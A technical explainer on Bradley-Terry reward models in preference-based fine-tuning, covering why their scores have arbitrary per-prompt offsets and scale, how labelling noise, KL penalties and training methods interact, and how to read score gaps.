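# The arbitrary scale and offset of Bradley-Terry reward models in preference-based fine-tuning

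## What is a preference-trained reward model, and how is it used in fine-tuning?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to fine-tune a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

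RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one stage in a longer training sequence that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference-trained reward models matter most when quality is a matter of judgement that no program can check, such as the tone of a reply or the usefulness of a summary.

### From comparisons to scores

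In early experiments at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to score responses with absolute numbers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports in a footnote that they stopped because people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already reached a similar view in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Their contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison. A rating out of ten requires the annotator to apply the same standard across hundreds of items, whereas a comparison only requires a choice between the items on the screen. However, a comparison doesn't record how large the difference was, or whether both responses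 were good or both were bad.

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, derives this formula from an older one, in which each item has a positive strength and its probability of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting each strength to the exponential of a score gives the formula above. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

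Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so its unit is the logit.

The network that produces the scores is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. For each labelled pair, with y_w the response that the annotator chose and y_l the one that the annotator rejected, training minimizes the loss

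−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and it approaches zero as the gap grows in the right direction. Its pull on the gap is equal to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong choice: a pair at 95% pulls a tenth as hard as a pair at 50%. When annotators disagree about a pair, the pulls in the two directions balance where the predicted probability matches the proportion of annotators on each side. (Ziegler and colleagues in fact asked for the best of four responses and used the corresponding formula for four options. With two options it reduces to the loss above.)

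### From scores to a fine-tuned model

In the language of reinforcement learning, the model under training is a policy, π, which gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). The reference policy, π_ref, is the model from which fine-tuning starts. The standard objective is to maximize, on average over prompts,

expected r(x, y) − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence multiplied by a coefficient, beta. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the responses that the new policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies agree. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A response that the new policy produces about 2.7 times as often as the reference policy has a log ratio of one nat.

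*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) notes that the text also tends to deteriorate without the penalty. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was part of the task, because their annotators judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

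The objective has a known optimum:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / beta) over all responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective for a single prompt gives beta · log Z(x) − beta · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy.

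At the optimum, the fine-tuned policy's odds of producing A rather than B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / beta).

### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of an email, and the reference policy has only two possible responses. Response A, which mentions the email's deadline, has probability 0.25, and response B, which omits it, has probability 0.75. Four annotators compare the two, and three choose A.

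A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores A higher than B by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 logits. It might score A at 2.3 and B at 1.2, but scores of 0.3 and −0.8 would fit equally well.

Fine-tuning starts from a reference policy whose odds of A against B are 1 to 3. With beta at 1, the optimal policy multiplies those odds by 3, which matches the annotators' odds of preferring A. It then gives each response half the time, at a divergence of about 0.14 nats from the reference. With beta at 0.5, the multiplier is 9, so A rises to 75% and the divergence to about 0.55 nats. With beta at 0.1, the multiplier is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and the policy almost never gives B, although one annotator in four preferred it.

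A beta of 0.1 has precedent. After rescaling scores to a variance of 1, Ziegler and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In their style tasks, they adjusted beta during training to reach a target divergence of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

### How training approaches the optimum

Developers can't compute Z(x) in practice because it is a sum over every possible response. Instead, they approach the optimum by sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them, and raising the probability of those that score higher than expected. A response's advantage is the difference between its score and the expected score. The main methods differ in how they estimate the expected score.

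Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward at each token, and derives the advantage from the difference between the reward received and the prediction. It also clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to a narrow range around 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that this removes the incentive for a very large step in a single update. In language model fine-tuning, the reward model's score arrives only at the last token, while every token has its own KL penalty term.

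REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues introduced to RLHF, does not use a value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward, including the KL penalty, with the average reward of the others. It outperformed PPO in their experiments on summarization and dialogue.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also samples a group of responses to each prompt (64 in that paper). To compute each response's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean score from the response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. *DeepSeekMath* notes that group-relative advantages suit reward models because reward models also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. If the two summaries above formed a group of two, their RLOO advantages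 would be +1.1 and −1.1 (ignoring the KL penalty), and their GRPO advantages would be +1 and −1.

The advantage and the clipped loss are separate choices. *OR Else* (2026), for example, keeps GRPO's advantages but replaces the clipped loss. The reward score affects the policy only through the advantage, so a change in the scores would show up there. The KL penalty is also optional. Lambert observes that it has become less common as the field has moved towards automatically checkable rewards, and that many developers of reasoning models switch it off.

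Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the optimum for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = beta · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + beta · log Z(x).

The term beta · log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, which the developer can minimize directly over the policy. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied rewards put in the wrong order. On the two summaries, DPO with beta at 1 ends at the same even split as before if the labels reflect the true preference probabilities. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and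 colleagues, 2024) relays a warning that in practice DPO can regularize too little and settle on a single response.

### Labelling temperature

So far the score has stood directly behind the choices. It helps to separate what annotators care about from how reliably they act on it. Let u be the utility of a response, the quantity that the annotators are trying to judge, in whatever unit one likes to measure it. The labelling temperature t is the noise in their choices:

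P(A preferred to B) = σ((u(x, A) − u(x, B)) / t).

Suppose two annotators want the same thing from a summary. One checks both summaries against the original email and picks the better one 88% of the time, while the other skims in a hurry and picks it 62% of the time. If the gap in utility is 1, the careful annotator has a temperature of 0.5 and the hurried one a temperature of 2. An annotator with a temperature close to zero would almost always pick the better summary, and one with a very high temperature would choose almost at random. The material can also raise the temperature, since even a careful reader will choose less consistently between summaries of a forty-page contract than between summaries of a short email.

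Real labels are very noisy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that its authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time on four-way comparisons, where random guessing gives 25% agreement. They agreed with their contracted labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. These figures don't translate directly into a temperature, because many of the responses were close in quality, and a small gap in utility lowers agreement just as a high temperature does.

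Temperature does not account for every departure from careful judgement. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, however large the difference in utility, which caps the probability of choosing the better option at 95%. A higher temperature imposes no such cap, because a large enough difference can still push the probability above 95%. Haste can also change what people are judging. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers worked quickly by checking mainly whether a summary copied its source. Such labellers may be very consistent, in which case they have a low temperature but a different utility.

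In this field, "temperature" also refers to two quantities unrelated to annotators' noise. Calandriello and colleagues use it for the KL coefficient, and developers use it for a setting that controls how random a language model's sampling is.

### A score without a zero or a unit

A reward model would learn a gap of 2 logits between the two summaries if trained only on the careful annotator's choices, and a gap of 0.5 if trained only on the hurried annotator's, even though the difference in utility is the same. In general, the fitted score r is u/t plus an offset, a constant that the comparisons do not determine and that may differ from prompt to prompt. A gap in logits therefore measures how lopsided the choices are, which depends on the annotators as well as the responses.

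In early work, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, noting that the position of the rewards was underdetermined. Ziegler and colleagues normalized theirs to keep the scale consistent across training. Both normalizations are conventions that the developer chooses. The KL penalty needs no such convention because it is zero when the policy equals the reference policy and is measured in nats regardless of who labelled the data. The fine-tuning objective combines this penalty with a reward that has no natural zero or unit of quality, and beta sets how much reward offsets one nat of KL.

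## Which changes to the rewards leave the comparison data equally likely?

Some changes to the scores leave the probability of every choice unchanged. More data can't rule out such a change, because the old and new scores predict the same proportion of each label. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data would determine it, and partially identified if the data only narrow it down to a set of candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) describes this set by listing the transformations that turn one candidate into another.

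Few changes to the rewards of a Bradley-Terry model leave the comparison data equally likely. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt always does so. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does so only if the noise in the labels grows by the same factor.

### One free constant for each prompt

Take any scores r and any function c that depends on the prompt alone, and let r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

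r'(x, A) − r'(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so r' and r fit any set of within-prompt comparisons equally well.

Conversely, any change to the rewards that preserves every choice probability must add the same amount, c(x), to the scores of all responses to a prompt x. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so each probability corresponds to exactly one gap between scores. If r' and r give the same probability of choosing A over B, they give the same gap, and rearranging gives r'(x, A) − r(x, A) = r'(x, B) − r(x, B). The two sets of scores therefore differ by the same amount on A as on B, and by the same argument on every other response to that prompt. This amount can be chosen independently for each prompt, so a dataset with 50,000 prompts leaves 50,000 free constants.

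Suppose the two summaries of the email score 2.3 and 1.2, and two poems written for another prompt score 0.4 and −1.8. Subtracting 3 from both summaries' scores and adding 10 to both poems' scores doesn't change the model's prediction for either pair. But the better summary goes from 1.9 points above the better poem to 11.1 points below it, and the labels are equally consistent with both rankings.

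The point is easy to miss because other uses of the Bradley-Terry model have only one free constant. In a chatbot arena, people compare answers from pairs of language models to produce one rating for each model. All the models compete in a single pool, so the only free constant is one added to every rating. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, likewise write that a reward model can recover the true reward up to "an additive constant", but their analysis allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, which standard preference data do not contain.

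A trained network returns definite scores, so something other than the labels must set its offsets. The clearest example is the bias of the last layer, a constant added to every score. It raises the scores of the chosen and rejected responses equally, so its gradient under the Bradley-Terry loss is exactly zero, and it stays at its initial value unless the developer adds another term to the loss. Offsets that vary between prompts arise less directly, because training changes the weights to widen or narrow the gaps between scores for the same prompt, and these changes also shift the prompt's average score. The shift depends on the initialization, the architecture and the other prompts in the data.

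### Doubling the scores changes the likelihood

The training loss depends on the scale of the rewards, and the fitted score has a definite unit, the logit. In the email example, the fitted gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, gives the four labels, in the order they arrived, a probability of 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.105. Doubling all the scores raises the gap to 2.20 and A's probability to 90%, but lowers the probability of the same four labels to 0.073. Halving the original scores also lowers it, to 0.093. With 400 annotators who split three to one, the labels are about 10¹⁶ times as likely under the original scores as under the doubled ones.

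Multiplying the scores of a reward model by a constant can change the choice probabilities, because the standard training loss fixes the size of the noise. Statements to the contrary are common. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual page for a program that fits choice models, states, "Multiplying the utilities by a constant does not change the choice probabilities." This is true if the utilities include the random part of the choice, because the noise is then multiplied too, and the formulas that follow in the manual do multiply both parts.

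Because the labelling temperature divides the utility gap, multiplying every utility and the temperature by the same factor k leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Together with the offsets, that is all the freedom there is. If (u, t) and (u', t') predict the same choices everywhere, then u'/t' and u/t can differ only by an offset for each prompt, and so

u'(x, y) = (t'/t) · u(x, y) + c(x).

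The free choices are one positive factor for the whole dataset and one constant for each prompt. The data cannot determine u and t separately, because only the ratio u/t enters the likelihood.

| Utility gap | Labelling temperature | Gap in logits | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 2.20 | 2 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 2.20 | 1 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 1.10 | 2 | 0.55 | 63% |

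The first two rows are two possible explanations of the same labels. Either the summaries' rewards differ by 1.10 and the annotators have a temperature of 1, or the rewards differ by 2.20 and the annotators are twice as noisy, with a temperature of 2. Labels from a thousand more annotators would give a more precise estimate of the 75%, and so of the 1.10 logits, but wouldn't show which row is right. Fitting with the temperature set to 1 selects the first row by convention.

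If all the labels share one temperature, the comparison data still determine the ratios between utility gaps. If 90% of annotators prefer the better poem, the gap between the poems is 2.20 logits, twice the gap between the summaries. The two utility gaps are 1.10 and 2.20 at a temperature of 1, and 2.20 and 4.39 at a temperature of 2, so the second is twice the first in both cases. It therefore makes sense to compare gaps across prompts, but not levels.

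### Labels without noise fix only the order

One might expect perfectly consistent annotators to give the most informative labels. For the size of the differences, the opposite is true. An annotator who always picks the response with the higher utility provides only an order, and any strictly increasing transformation of the utilities, even a different one for each prompt, yields the same labels. (A Bradley-Terry model trained on such labels has no finite best fit, because no finite gap gives a probability of 100%.)

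Three responses to one prompt with utilities 3, 2 and 0 produce the same noise-free labels as three with utilities 3, 0.1 and 0. With Bradley-Terry noise at a temperature of 1, annotators prefer the second response to the third 88% of the time in the first case and 52% of the time in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons with Boltzmann noise (their name for the noise in the Bradley-Terry model) leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than noise-free comparisons.

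The order of the responses is enough for a developer who samples several finished responses and keeps the best one. Sun and colleagues build on this when they propose training reward models as ordinary classifiers whose scores need only rank responses correctly. But the order isn't enough to choose between policies that produce responses at random. Suppose one policy produces the first or the third response with equal probability, and another always produces the second. The first policy has an expected utility of 1.5 in both cases, while the second has 2 in one and 0.1 in the other. Which policy is better depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which can't be inferred from noise-free labels.

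### What the identifiability theorems add

The results so far treat a whole response as a single choice. Skalse and colleagues work in the more general setting of reinforcement learning, where an agent takes actions to move between states. The reward function assigns a number to each transition, and a trajectory's return is the discounted sum of those numbers. Text generation fits this setting if the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each action is the next token. The theorems assume unlimited data, so the exact probability of each choice is known for every pair.

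Under their theorem on noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, two kinds of change to the reward leave the comparison data equally likely. The first is any change to the reward for transitions that the agent can never reach, which has no effect in that environment. The second is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where γ is the discount factor. In a trajectory's return, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ of the initial state remains. The theorem requires Φ to be the same in every initial state, so all returns shift by the same amount.

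This gives one constant overall, whereas the derivation above gave one for each prompt. The results differ because the theorem assumes that annotators also compare trajectories that begin in different initial states. If the initial states are prompts, an annotator would have to judge whether a summary of an email is better than a poem about the sea. If annotators compare only trajectories with the same starting point, the potential of each initial state can vary freely, so each prompt again has its own arbitrary offset.

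A second theorem shows that comparisons between arbitrary trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, with no free constant. The fragments include the empty one, which has a return of zero, so comparing a single step with it shows how far the step's reward lies above or below zero. Ordinary comparisons between two chatbot responses have no counterpart to the empty fragment.

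Neither theorem includes multiplication by a constant among the permitted changes, because the noise level is given in both. Skalse and colleagues express the noise level as an inverse temperature, which corresponds to 1/t. If the inverse temperature is unknown, multiplying the reward by k and dividing the inverse temperature by k leaves every choice probability unchanged, just as multiplying both u and t by k does.

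#### Demonstrations

Demonstrations, in which people write responses instead of choosing between them, can leave the offsets and the pair (u, t) as undetermined as comparisons do. Researchers who infer rewards from demonstrations often assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its advantage. If the person writes a whole response in one step, the probability of writing y is proportional to exp(u(x, y) / t). The log odds of writing A rather than B are then (u(x, A) − u(x, B)) / t, the same quantity that comparisons reveal. Someone who writes the summary with the deadline three times as often as the one without it gives the same log odds, ln 3, as annotators who prefer it three to one.

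Over several steps, demonstrations are consistent with more reward functions than comparisons of complete trajectories are. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, where the potential can take any values in the initial states, and redistribution among next states. Redistribution raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others while keeping the action's expected reward constant. It changes nothing within a single reply, because adding a token leads to exactly one next state. In a conversation, however, the next state also depends on what the user writes back, and the demonstrator's behaviour reflects only an average over the user's possible replies. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward learned from such data can be essentially arbitrary in an environment with different transition probabilities,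 which here would mean users who reply differently.

#### Which ambiguities are harmless

An ambiguity does no harm if every candidate reward leads to the same policy. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of data are good enough if the aim is to maximize expected return, because neither potential shaping nor multiplication by a positive constant changes which policies are optimal. Noise-free comparisons are the notable exception, as the two policies above illustrate.

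Fewer changes to the reward leave the result of KL-regularized fine-tuning unchanged. Skalse and colleagues analyse the closely related maximum causal entropy policy, which receives a bonus of fixed weight for randomness. (An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.) Potential shaping does not affect this policy, but doubling the reward does. The same holds for fine-tuning, because its optimal policy depends on the score gaps divided by beta. At the exact optimum, a per-prompt offset has no effect because it cancels from the gaps. A scale factor changes the policy unless beta changes by the same factor, so the arbitrary unit of utility matters whenever a developer chooses beta.

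*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) characterizes the rewards that share one KL-regularized optimal policy as those that differ by potential shaping. When a whole response counts as one action, potential shaping only adds a constant for each prompt. When each token or reasoning step counts as an action, it can also move reward from one step to another. Such a move doesn't affect comparisons between finished responses, because the changes add up to the same total for every response to the prompt. It can affect comparisons between unfinished chains of reasoning, which Kim and colleagues study, because the changes so far may add up to different totals.

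### The scale parameter in econometrics

Economists encountered both ambiguities long before reward models existed. In a discrete-choice model of a traveller who can go to work by car or by bus, each option has a utility, which is the sum of a part that depends on measured attributes, such as time and cost, and a random error. The traveller chooses the option with the higher utility.

Kenneth Train's 2009 textbook, on which SAS bases its account, treats location and scale as separate problems. It illustrates the location problem with a traveller's age, which is the same whether the traveller takes the car or the bus. Any direct effect of age on both utilities therefore cancels, and the researcher can estimate only how age shifts the preference for the bus relative to the car. SAS's program issues a warning about any variable that does not differ between the alternatives. A prompt has the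 same role as the traveller's age. Within-prompt comparisons cannot identify a coefficient for prompt length alone, but they can identify a preference for longer answers to longer prompts.

For scale, Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, start from the utility αx + ε/s, where x stands for the attributes, α for their weights and ε for an error of standard size. A larger s means less noise, so the economists' scale parameter s is the inverse of the labelling temperature. Because utility has no units, they can multiply through by s to get (αs)x + ε, so the choices determine only the product αs. Researchers often say that they normalize the scale to 1, and Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that this just means that only the product is identified.

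The scale s cancels in ratios of weights. For example, the weight on travel time divided by the weight on cost gives the amount that a traveller would pay to save a minute. Ratios of reward gaps are meaningful for the same reason. The weights themselves depend on the scale. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, by Davis, Burton and Kragt, uses data from two choice experiments to show that reported parameters vary with arbitrary normalization decisions, and gives examples of published papers that misinterpret them. The choice of error distribution also changes the weights. The usual logit model has an error variance of about 1.6, so according to SAS its coefficients are larger by a factor of the square root of 1.6, or almost 1.3, than those of a model with a variance of 1, even though the preferences are the same.

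In the econometric literature, Hess and Train interpret the noise more broadly, as everything that influences a choice but is missing from the model. A person whose choices depend heavily on such factors looks erratic to the researcher, however deliberate the choices are. Similarly, a careful annotator may have a high labelling temperature because of a preference that the reward model does not represent, such as a personal taste for British spelling.

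The scale is even harder to separate from differences in taste when it varies from person to person. Both of Hess's papers argue that the usual random-coefficient models fail to separate the two. Hess and Rose make an exception for models that tie the scale to measured facts about the respondent or the task, and cite a 1993 paper by Swait and Louviere as one example.

### What the result assumes

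Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from an account of how annotators choose. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal error to the utility of each response, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. The probability of choosing response A over response B is then the probability that B's error minus A's error is less than A's utility minus B's utility. If the errors are independent and follow Gumbel distributions (skewed bell curves) with the same scale t, their difference follows a logistic distribution, which yields the Bradley-Terry formula with labelling temperature t. The standard deviation of each error is about 1.28t, so the labelling temperature measures the typical size of an annotator's error in units of utility.

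The shape of this distribution determines how a probability translates into a gap. Thurstone's 1927 model uses normally distributed errors instead. If the difference between the errors has a standard normal distribution, a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.67 and a 99.9% preference to a gap of 3.09, a ratio of about 4.6. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gaps are 1.10 and 6.91, a ratio of about 6.3. A change of units therefore preserves the ratios of gaps only within a single model of the noise.

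In principle, data can distinguish the Bradley-Terry model from Thurstone's. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C, and Thurstone's predicts 91%. But detecting a difference that small would take several thousand labels on the same three responses. Skalse and colleagues also caution that their theorems rely heavily on the exact structure of the noise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be entirely free of misspecification.

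The derivation also assumes one temperature for all the labels. If each prompt has its own temperature, it also has its own free scale factor, so the reward gap between two summaries can't be meaningfully compared with the gap between two poems. If annotators differ in temperature, their pooled choices no longer follow a single logistic curve.

Finally, the rewards for a prompt share a single free constant only if comparisons link all of its responses, directly or through other responses. If a prompt has four responses and annotators compare only A with B and C with D, the data leave two free constants for that prompt and don't show whether A is better than C.

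Chatbot arenas easily meet this condition. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, where each model took part in over 26,000 on average. Preference datasets are far sparser. A typical response appears in a single comparison, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons, and one label per pair is not enough to estimate a probability.

Reward modelling works despite this because the network learns a function of the text's features rather than a separate number for each response, so labels on similar pairs take the place of repeated labels on the same pair. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward meets certain smoothness conditions, the network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. For a response unlike any in the comparisons, the gap depends on how the network happens to generalize.

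## What does the size of a reward score mean?

In a well-calibrated reward model, the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt gives the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. A single score has no such meaning, and neither does the difference between scores for different prompts. Real reward models are often poorly calibrated, and their score gaps depend partly on how long the developer trained the network, how the network represents the responses and which responses the annotators compared.

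### Reading a gap

A gap in logits converts into Elo points as well as into a probability. The Elo system gives a chess player who is D points ahead an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is the logistic function with the lead measured in a different unit. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or 2.30 logits, so one logit is about 174 points.

| Gap in logits | Probability of preferring the higher-scoring response | Lead in Elo points |
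|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 869 |

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts, using the open Pythia models. For one post, its 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −1.66 to the human-written reference summary, −3.42 to a summary from a model trained only by imitation, and 2.87 to a summary from a model fine-tuned with PPO. The reference scores 1.76 logits higher than the imitation model's summary, which predicts that annotators would prefer it 85% of the time. The PPO summary scores 4.53 logits higher than the reference, which predicts 99%. The reference's negative score doesn't mean it is a bad summary, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

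These predictions are accurate only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response in 73% of the pairs to which the model assigns a probability of 73%. Calibration describes an average, so a calibrated model can still be wrong about particular kinds of pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain under two weather patterns. If it rains on 20% of the days under one pattern and 40% under the other, the forecast is calibrated overall but wrong under each. Similarly, among the pairs to which a reward model assigns 73%, annotators might prefer the higher-scoring response 90% of the time for summaries and 56% of the time for poems.

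### Average reward and reward thresholds

A rise in average reward during fine-tuning can be informative if the same reward model scores the old and new policies on the same prompts, because each prompt's offset then cancels from the difference. A rise of 0.5 means that the new policy's responses score half a logit higher on average than the old policy's. The average on its own has no meaning, and averages from different reward models aren't comparable.

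Changing the mix of prompts can also change the average reward. In the previous section, the email summaries scored 2.3 and 1.2, and the poems scored 0.4 and −1.8. A policy that always gives the better response has an average reward of 1.35 if half the prompts ask for the summary and half for the poem. If four in five ask for the summary, the average rises to 1.92, although the policy is the same.

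Even on fixed prompts, a higher average reward doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. Suppose a new policy gains 10 logits on one prompt in ten and loses half a logit on each of the others. Its average reward rises by 0.55, but annotators would prefer the old policy's responses 56% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example, in which the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and three responses have scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2. A policy that gives the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third has an average reward of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third response has a lower average, 0.69, but wins 50.5% of comparisons against the mixed policy.

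Fine-tuning can also produce responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the policy moved about 50 and 85 nats from the reference policy and scored higher on the fine-tuning objective than in the other runs. But a GPT model acting as judge preferred the summaries from these two runs to the human references less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

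Developers also use reward thresholds to filter data, for example by keeping only responses that score above 1. With the scores above, this threshold keeps both summaries and discards both poems, even though 90% of annotators prefer the better poem to the other and only 75% prefer the better summary. Adding 2 to both poems' scores would fit the comparison data equally well, but the better poem would then pass the threshold. Developers could avoid this problem by using score gaps within each prompt, keeping either the best of several responses or those that beat a reference response by a set margin.

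An absolute threshold may still work if the network gives similar offsets to all prompts. The comparisons don't ensure this, so the developer would have to check it with another kind of label. Similarly, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that safety filters and other uses that depend on calibrated confidence need an extra calibration layer on top of the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, their calibration and their effect on the fine-tuned model, instead of reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

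### Why the gaps keep growing

The labels in a typical preference dataset put no upper limit on the gaps between scores. In 1957, Ford worked out when a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each item has a finite and unique best fit, once a convention fixes the free constant. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) restates his condition: however the items are split into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first.

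The two email summaries meet this condition when four annotators split three to one, because each summary was chosen at least once. If only one annotator compares them and chooses A, the condition fails because B was never chosen. The loss on that one label is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum.

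A reward model scores every response with the same weights. If it represents two pairs the same way but they have opposite labels, it can't fit both labels, which keeps the reward gap within each pair finite. But if the network can order every training pair as labeled, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair. Networks with billions of parameters can often fit the labeled order of all the tens of thousands of pairs in a preference dataset. No finite weights then maximize the likelihood, even if the annotators were very noisy.

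Training therefore stops while the loss is still falling, and the loss falls more slowly as the gap grows. If nothing else limits the gap, it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so ten times as many steps on the same pair add about 2.3 logits.

Many developers train for only one pass over the data, as Huang and colleagues did with their 92,858 pairs. Every label is then new to the network, so overconfident predictions cause large losses that push the reward gaps back down. By a second or third pass, the network may have memorized the labels, in which case this correction disappears.

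Regularization can give the loss a finite minimum, but the developer's settings then determine where it lies. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, prove this for a reward model that predicts a probability distribution over the preference probability. Their loss penalizes the KL divergence of this distribution from a uniform one, with weight λ. For a pair with one label, the best predicted probability of the chosen response is

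(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ).

This is the proportion of votes the chosen response would have if each response started with one imaginary vote and the label added 1/λ votes to the chosen one. The corresponding gap is ln(1 + 1/λ), which is 0.69 logits when λ is 1, 1.10 when λ is 0.5 and 2.40 when λ is 0.1. Hong, Tang and Wang try all three values as the base setting, which they divide by the number of example preferences in the model's prompt to get λ. With one example, λ equals the base setting, so the best gap for the same label can vary by a factor of 3.5.

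Label smoothing, another common regularizer, treats each label as slightly uncertain. If the developer sets the chance that a label is wrong to 10%, the loss on a single label is lowest when the preferred response scores ln 9, or 2.20 logits, above the other, regardless of the annotators' actual error rate.

### What grows inside the network

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, examined which part of the network makes the scores larger. The score is the dot product of the last layer's weights W (the head) and the hidden state h, the vector that represents the prompt and response. The gap between two responses is therefore

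W · (h_w − h_l),

where h_w and h_l are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. It can grow because W gets longer, because the two hidden states move apart or because their difference turns towards W.

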